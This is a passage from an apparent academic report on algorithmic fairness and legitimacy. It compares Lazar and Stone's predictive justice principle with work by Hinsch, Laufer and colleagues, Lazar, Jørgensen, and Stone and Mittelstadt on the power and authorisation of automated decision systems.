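Lazar and Stone could accept all of this, since they concede that just outcomes and procedures matter more than just predictions. The Kentucky case also gives them a reason to assess the scores and the judges' responses separately, because looking only at who got bail would not have shown which to change. Narayanan himself lists a few cases in which the algorithm was the problem and its owner acted, such as a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned after finding it was biased against women.

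Some of Narayanan's other examples show how little the principle covers. Journalists found that a German program for assessing job applicants on video gave much higher scores when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If nobody can predict job performance from such videos, nobody can make the program work better for disadvantaged applicants, so the program satisfies the principle. Narayanan thinks it is demeaning to make people perform for such a machine, even if it treats every group alike. Lazar and Stone would need other grounds to object to its use.

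His most serious challenge is about who has the authority to decide how much disparity is acceptable when a company's efficient policy reproduces old inequalities. He thinks this is a question for democratic politics, not for scholars. Lazar and Stone also distrust engineers who impose their own idea of a just society. But their principle tells engineers to accept some loss of performance for advantaged groups as long as it isn't "disproportionate", and deciding how much is too much looks like the kind of political judgment they want engineers to avoid. They can reply that engineers need no such judgment when they can improve a model for disadvantaged groups without making it worse for advantaged ones. In harder cases, they may have to let a public authority decide how much loss to one group is acceptable for a given gain to the other.

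Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also holds that predictive models "in themselves" are neither fair nor unfair, and that they can be morally assessed only as part of a social practice. He defends a single standard for assessing them, equal predictive values across groups. He treats this standard as all there is to non-discrimination in procedures, and leaves unjust burdens and outcomes to a separate theory of distributive justice.

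Hinsch prefers predictive values to false positive rates because of what the decision-maker knows. A false positive rate describes people who lack the predicted feature, and a bank deciding on loans doesn't yet know who they are. It knows only whom the model has flagged, so it should consider the risk that a flagged person is a false alarm. Hinsch gives the example of an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. For him, the false positive rate is the risk of a wrongful search. But the security staff don't know what he knows, and Hinsch thinks it would be unreasonable to forbid them ever to act on what they have reason to believe. In 2023 he defended error rates as a measure of fairness, which he now thinks was a mistake.

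Lazar and Stone would probably agree with Hinsch about one of his examples. Tests of cognitive ability often predict job performance less well for women than for men. Hinsch explains that fewer women have held leading positions, so there is less data on successful women, and predictions about them are less reliable. He calls the resulting risk of misclassification unfair. Lazar and Stone would see this as a typical case of past injustice making a model worse for the people who suffered it.

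Lazar and Stone would disagree with Hinsch about the remedy. If a model's predictive values were equal for men and women, and new data would raise them only for women, Lazar and Stone's principle, taken literally, would require using the data. Hinsch's standard gives no reason to use it and might even count against doing so, though he allows some difference between the groups. If the values were lower for women, a developer could meet Hinsch's standard by making the model worse for men, as long as its predictions were still reasonably reliable, which he requires separately.

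Hinsch also argues against tying fairness to groups with a history of disadvantage. He thinks it is circular to explain discrimination as the wrongful treatment of groups that have suffered discrimination, and he points out that scoring programs can disadvantage new groups, such as people with an unusual combination of traits, whom nobody had mistreated before. The circularity objection does not seem to apply to Lazar and Stone, because one can identify a disadvantaged group by its housing, wealth or health without first deciding whether a model treats it unjustly. Their principle is limited, however, because it does not protect the new groups.

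But groups are a problem for Hinsch too, since he wants equal predictive values across all of them. Hellman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lily Hu that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, but that only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated for every group people belong to. Much the same is probably true of predictive values. Hinsch therefore needs a way to choose which groups count, and background injustice is an obvious candidate.

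### Proving that a better model was available

A critic who claims that a model violates Lazar and Stone's principle has to show that someone could have improved it. American discrimination law raises a similar problem. A woman refused a loan can show that the lender approves fewer women than men, and the lender can answer that its model serves a legitimate business purpose. She can still win if she produces a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller gap in approvals. Developers can often build many equally accurate models that make different mistakes, so such alternatives should be common.

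*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains why such an algorithm is hard to recognise. By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have both the data the lender used to build its model and a list of later applicants. She could then propose a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone on the new list. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and produce no gap in approval rates between groups on the new list, but no lender could use it. Yet no sharp line separates this rule from ordinary models that fit their training data too closely.

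Developers guard against this by testing a model on data that they kept out of its training. In court, no such data remain, because both sides have seen everything. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to estimate how an alternative model would perform on future applicants, and can only ask whether the alternative is reasonable. One sign that it is reasonable is simplicity, since the performance of simpler models tends to hold up better on new cases.

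Predictive injustice is probably even harder to prove than this. Anyone with the lender's records can count how many women and men it approved. To measure the model's performance, a critic also needs to know who would have repaid. Loans take years to repay, and the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model could therefore reject many reliable women without the lender's records showing the mistake.

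Small groups add a further difficulty because a model's accuracy for them is harder to estimate. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of accuracy for every group and testing whether the model reaches it, with allowance for chance. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose the minimum is 70%, and the model is correct for 65 of 100 people tested from some group. By their formula, the plausible range for its true accuracy is about 57% to 73%. Because that range includes 70%, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. If the model were correct for 650 of 1,000 people, the range would be about 63% to 67%, and both would fail it.

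Himmelreich and colleagues also require less than Lazar and Stone, whose predictive justice they cite as a related idea. They require only that the standard for disadvantaged groups be no lower than for anyone else. This is easier to check because it does not depend on what other models someone could have built.

Laufer and colleagues show that finding a less discriminatory model of equal value is computationally intractable in the worst case, but they argue that this is unlikely to stop developers in practice. When they randomly generated alternative models of the same type on real datasets, some had smaller gaps in approvals between groups on new data, sometimes without being less useful. They measured approvals rather than error rates, but a developer could search in the same way for a model that makes fewer mistakes about a disadvantaged group. Developers are also the ones who still have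 unused data to test the results on, which is a practical reason to give them this responsibility, as Lazar and Stone do.

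## From unjust models to the power of those who run them, 2023 to 2026

Developers who are responsible for how well a model works also control it. Lazar and Stone have written separately about what could entitle anyone to that control. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) cites their paper on predictive justice. His lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* and Stone's 2024 paper on legitimacy do not, so linking those two works to the paper is this report's comparison rather than Lazar and Stone's account of how their views developed. The two projects also overlapped in time, since *Automatic Authorities* revises a chapter that Lazar published in 2022, when the paper on predictive justice was still an unpublished manuscript. Lazar is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University, and Stone is a PhD student in the MINT Lab, which moved to Johns Hopkins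 in 2025.

### Three questions about power

Lazar defines power as a relation between people. A has power over B if A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires, but B cannot do the same to A. A bank that refuses a loan affects the applicant's interests, a program that blocks copying removes an option, and a search engine influences what people believe.

Power varies in degree (how large and reliable its effects are), in scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and in concentration (how many people are subject to it). Small effects on many people can add up. If an electorate is evenly split, someone who can make every voter slightly more likely to agree with them may decide the election.

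COMPAS is an example of how software concentrates power. Lazar writes that in the past, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive can, because the company's choice of one understanding of fairness over another "ramifies across thousands of cases".

Lazar thinks such power needs justifying even when its holder does good with it. It exposes people to the risk of interference, which limits their freedom. It also puts one person above another, however well the first treats the second. And it lets a few people set terms that a society should set together. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them. Lazar therefore asks what the power is for, how its holder exercises it, and who has the authority to hold it. The second question includes whether the holder acts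 consistently, explains decisions and lets people contest them.

Lazar's example of the "who" question is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could have helped health officials find people whom a patient had met but could not name, though with some loss of privacy. Google and Apple, whose systems the apps depended on, chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into the officials' own tracing. Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, not that the companies weighed the two values wrongly.

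He lists the question of whether predictive models can be unjust under "what". Showing that a model satisfies Lazar and Stone's principle therefore answers only part of one of his three questions.

### Why good results are not enough

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2025) applies the three questions to what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots. He first gave the argument as a Tanner Lecture at Stanford in 2023, and *Lecture I* (2024) is the version for his book *The Algorithmic City*, previously called *Connected by Code*. Lazar's CV on the MINT Lab website dates the book to 2026, but the lab's announcement describes it as forthcoming from Oxford University Press.

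The designers of an intermediary decide what people can do to each other through it. In Meta's virtual world Horizons, users cannot grope one another's avatars because the software keeps a boundary around each one. Lazar says the models judges use in bail decisions are not intermediaries, because they inform a human decision instead of connecting people. This part of his theory therefore does not cover COMPAS. But he thinks every relation of power raises the three questions, and that "how" and "who" matter most when the power is a power to govern. To govern is to decide the norms of an institution or community, put them into practice and, if necessary, enforce them.

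Suppose A governs B, C and D, and does them more good than harm. If no rules constrain A, the others still risk unjustified interference from A in future. If A alone decides what counts as good, and the others disagree but cannot hold A to account, they are neither A's equals nor in charge of their shared life. Lazar accepts that an emergency may justify unaccountable power. Otherwise, if A could answer these objections without undue burden by accepting limits and seeking authorisation, there is no need to override the objections, however large the benefits.

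Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, is a real example. Lazar finds many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the board exists only because Facebook created it, so it has no authority to govern. He makes the same complaint about companies that train chatbots to follow "human values". At best, this training improves what the chatbots do, but the companies still choose the values by themselves and largely in private.

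Lazar also thinks software can govern in a way that law usually cannot, by making it impossible to break the rules. He imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis, where software does this for every rule. The residents have no duty to obey, since they can't disobey, but they can still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules. They may not even know what the rules are. Law, by contrast, has to be public to guide people's behaviour, and people can break it, so they have some chance to criticise and resist it.

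In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, her comments on the lectures, Jørgensen (2023) replies that law often works like Pre-Emptopolis. Some options exist only because social rules create them, such as being married or having a credit history. A state can withhold these options without prohibiting anything. American law once prevented married women from holding property in their own names by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. Credit cards were common from the 1950s, but women could not have credit in their own names until 1974.

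Other options, such as speech, are hard to block selectively, whether by law or by software. When Chinese censors filtered out support for protests in 2022, people published long posts that repeated only the characters for "good", "yes" and "correct". Jørgensen concludes that how far power can rule out disobedience depends on the kind of option, not on whether the power is legal or algorithmic.

Her examples weaken Lazar's contrast between law and software, but they also extend his worry to more cases. Credit is a typical use of predictive models, and a lender's model that cannot assess people with short financial records may shut them out in much the same way, with no rule for them to challenge. Jørgensen recommends asking what options people need to avoid oppression, as well as who has the right to govern them. This brings the debate closer to predictive justice, which also concerns what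 people subject to predictions can demand.

### Legitimacy and fairness

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what gives anyone the right to make decisions about other people with automated systems. They call this a question of legitimacy and argue that fairness, accuracy and expertise are not enough to establish it. If you are better with money than a friend who spends impulsively, you would make fairer and more accurate decisions about your friend's finances, but that wouldn't give you the right to make them.

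They borrow Lazar's three questions but put fairness and accuracy under "how", whereas he puts predictive justice under "what". Either way, the "who" question remains open even if a model is perfectly just.

Stone and Mittelstadt also say that legitimacy comes before fairness, because working out how to use a power fairly tacitly accepts that someone should have it. This could be an objection to Lazar and Stone's paper, which is about improving models that perhaps nobody should be using. But one can recognise unfairness without first settling whether the power is legitimate. If the police have no right to search people on a certain street, and they search only the Black pedestrians, choosing people by race is a second wrong.

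Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of legitimacy. Consent rarely provides it when the stakes are high, because people often do not know about a system or cannot avoid it. A defendant, for example, cannot take their case to a court that has no risk scores. Public reason justifies power by appeal to considerations that no reasonable person would reject, but those considerations are too general to settle questions such as how many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over who holds power and within what limits.

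A bank that may already refuse loans can often use a model to do so without fresh authorisation. A model needs fresh authorisation when automation gives power to someone new or changes the power that someone already has. COMPAS did both, they argue, because it gave Northpointe influence over detention and let judges rely on scores that are hard to understand.

Stone's more recent work is about method and online platforms, according to his publication list on PhilPeople. His 2025 review article, *The Political Philosophy of Machine Learning for the Here and Now*, compares the approaches of two books, Mathias Risse's *Political Theory of the Digital Age* and Josh Simons's *Algorithms for the People*. Risse covers a wide range of the political questions that AI raises to update liberal egalitarian thought.

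*Platform Legitimacy Between Rights and Rule* (2026) connects a platform's legitimacy to when the public may interfere with it. The article considers the complaints that platforms have the power to violate rights, that they do harm without violating rights, and that they govern their users inappropriately. The third is close to Lazar's concern in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. A platform whose predictions work badly for disadvantaged users might be open to the first complaint or the second, depending on whether predictive injustice violates anyone's rights.

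### Powerful endorsers and unelected engineers

In Lazar and Stone's paper, an endorser's power makes an unjust model worse, but it seems to add no injustice if the model is not already unjust. In Lazar's work on power, by contrast, the power needs its own justification even if the model is faultless.

That work also suggests comparing endorsers by their power over the people their models affect, since size can mislead. Lazar's handout for the paper contrasts large technology companies with small contractors. But by the measures in *Automatic Authorities*, a contractor with ten employees whose model is used by every court in a country has more power over defendants than a large company whose model is being tested by one court. The large company's endorsement might still do more to make a bad model seem normal, so both kinds of influence probably matter.

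"On the Site of Predictive Justice" tells engineers to leave political decisions to people with proper authority. Lazar's remarks about Northpointe suggest that this is not enough, because even engineers with no political aims exercise power when they choose a measure of fairness. He also argues that consulting the people affected does not solve the problem as long as the company makes the final decision.

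Insurance regulation suggests how to keep the paper's division of labour. As Stone and Mittelstadt describe it, public bodies decide who may sell insurance, how much capital insurers need and what counts as discrimination, but do not set anyone's premium. Similarly, a regulator could decide what "disproportionate" means in Lazar and Stone's principle, and engineers could look for the best model within that limit. But the regulator would have to understand the available trade-offs, and may depend on the engineers to explain them.

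### An accurate model that nobody authorised

Suppose a state agency uses a risk model to look for benefit fraud. The model works equally well for every group and satisfies Lazar and Stone's principle. A contractor built the model and chose the score above which the agency suspends payments. The law allows the agency to investigate fraud, but no public body has approved the scoring or the contractor's role in it.

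| Question | Answer in this case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model reasonably work better for disadvantaged groups? | No | None needed |
| What is the power for? | Detecting fraud, which is a legitimate aim | None needed |
| How does the agency use it? | Claimants receive no notice, reasons or appeal | Notice, reasons and a right of appeal |
| Who decides whose payments stop? | In effect, the contractor | A law or regulation that approves the scoring and sets its limits |

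Neither remedy requires changing the model's predictions. The faults are in the agency's procedures and the contractor's role, which supports Lazar and Stone's view that people can assess a model separately from its use. But a favourable assessment of the model doesn't rule out that the agency is wronging everyone it scores.

This does not mean the agency must switch the model off at once. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate but could still permissibly enforce the law against murder. If officials would otherwise have to guess, and their guesses would be worse for disadvantaged claimants, the agency may have good reason to keep using the model while it seeks approval, though it would still owe claimants an answer about its authority.

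Now suppose instead that, after an open debate, the legislature approves a model that is wrong about 12% of disadvantaged claimants and 3% of everyone else. Another available model would cut the error rate for disadvantaged claimants to 6% without making anyone worse off. The agency is authorised to use the approved model, but that model violates Lazar and Stone's principle.

Lazar thinks that people have a weaker complaint about officials' mistakes if they helped authorise those officials and the officials took proper care. This view seems right for errors that are hard to avoid, but not for a decision not to use a better model. It is also least convincing for the people for whom the model works worst. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that unequal resources give people unequal influence over democratic decisions, so authorisation confers legitimacy only to a degree. The same background injustice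 that makes a model less accurate for a group can also give that group less say over whether the state adopts it.
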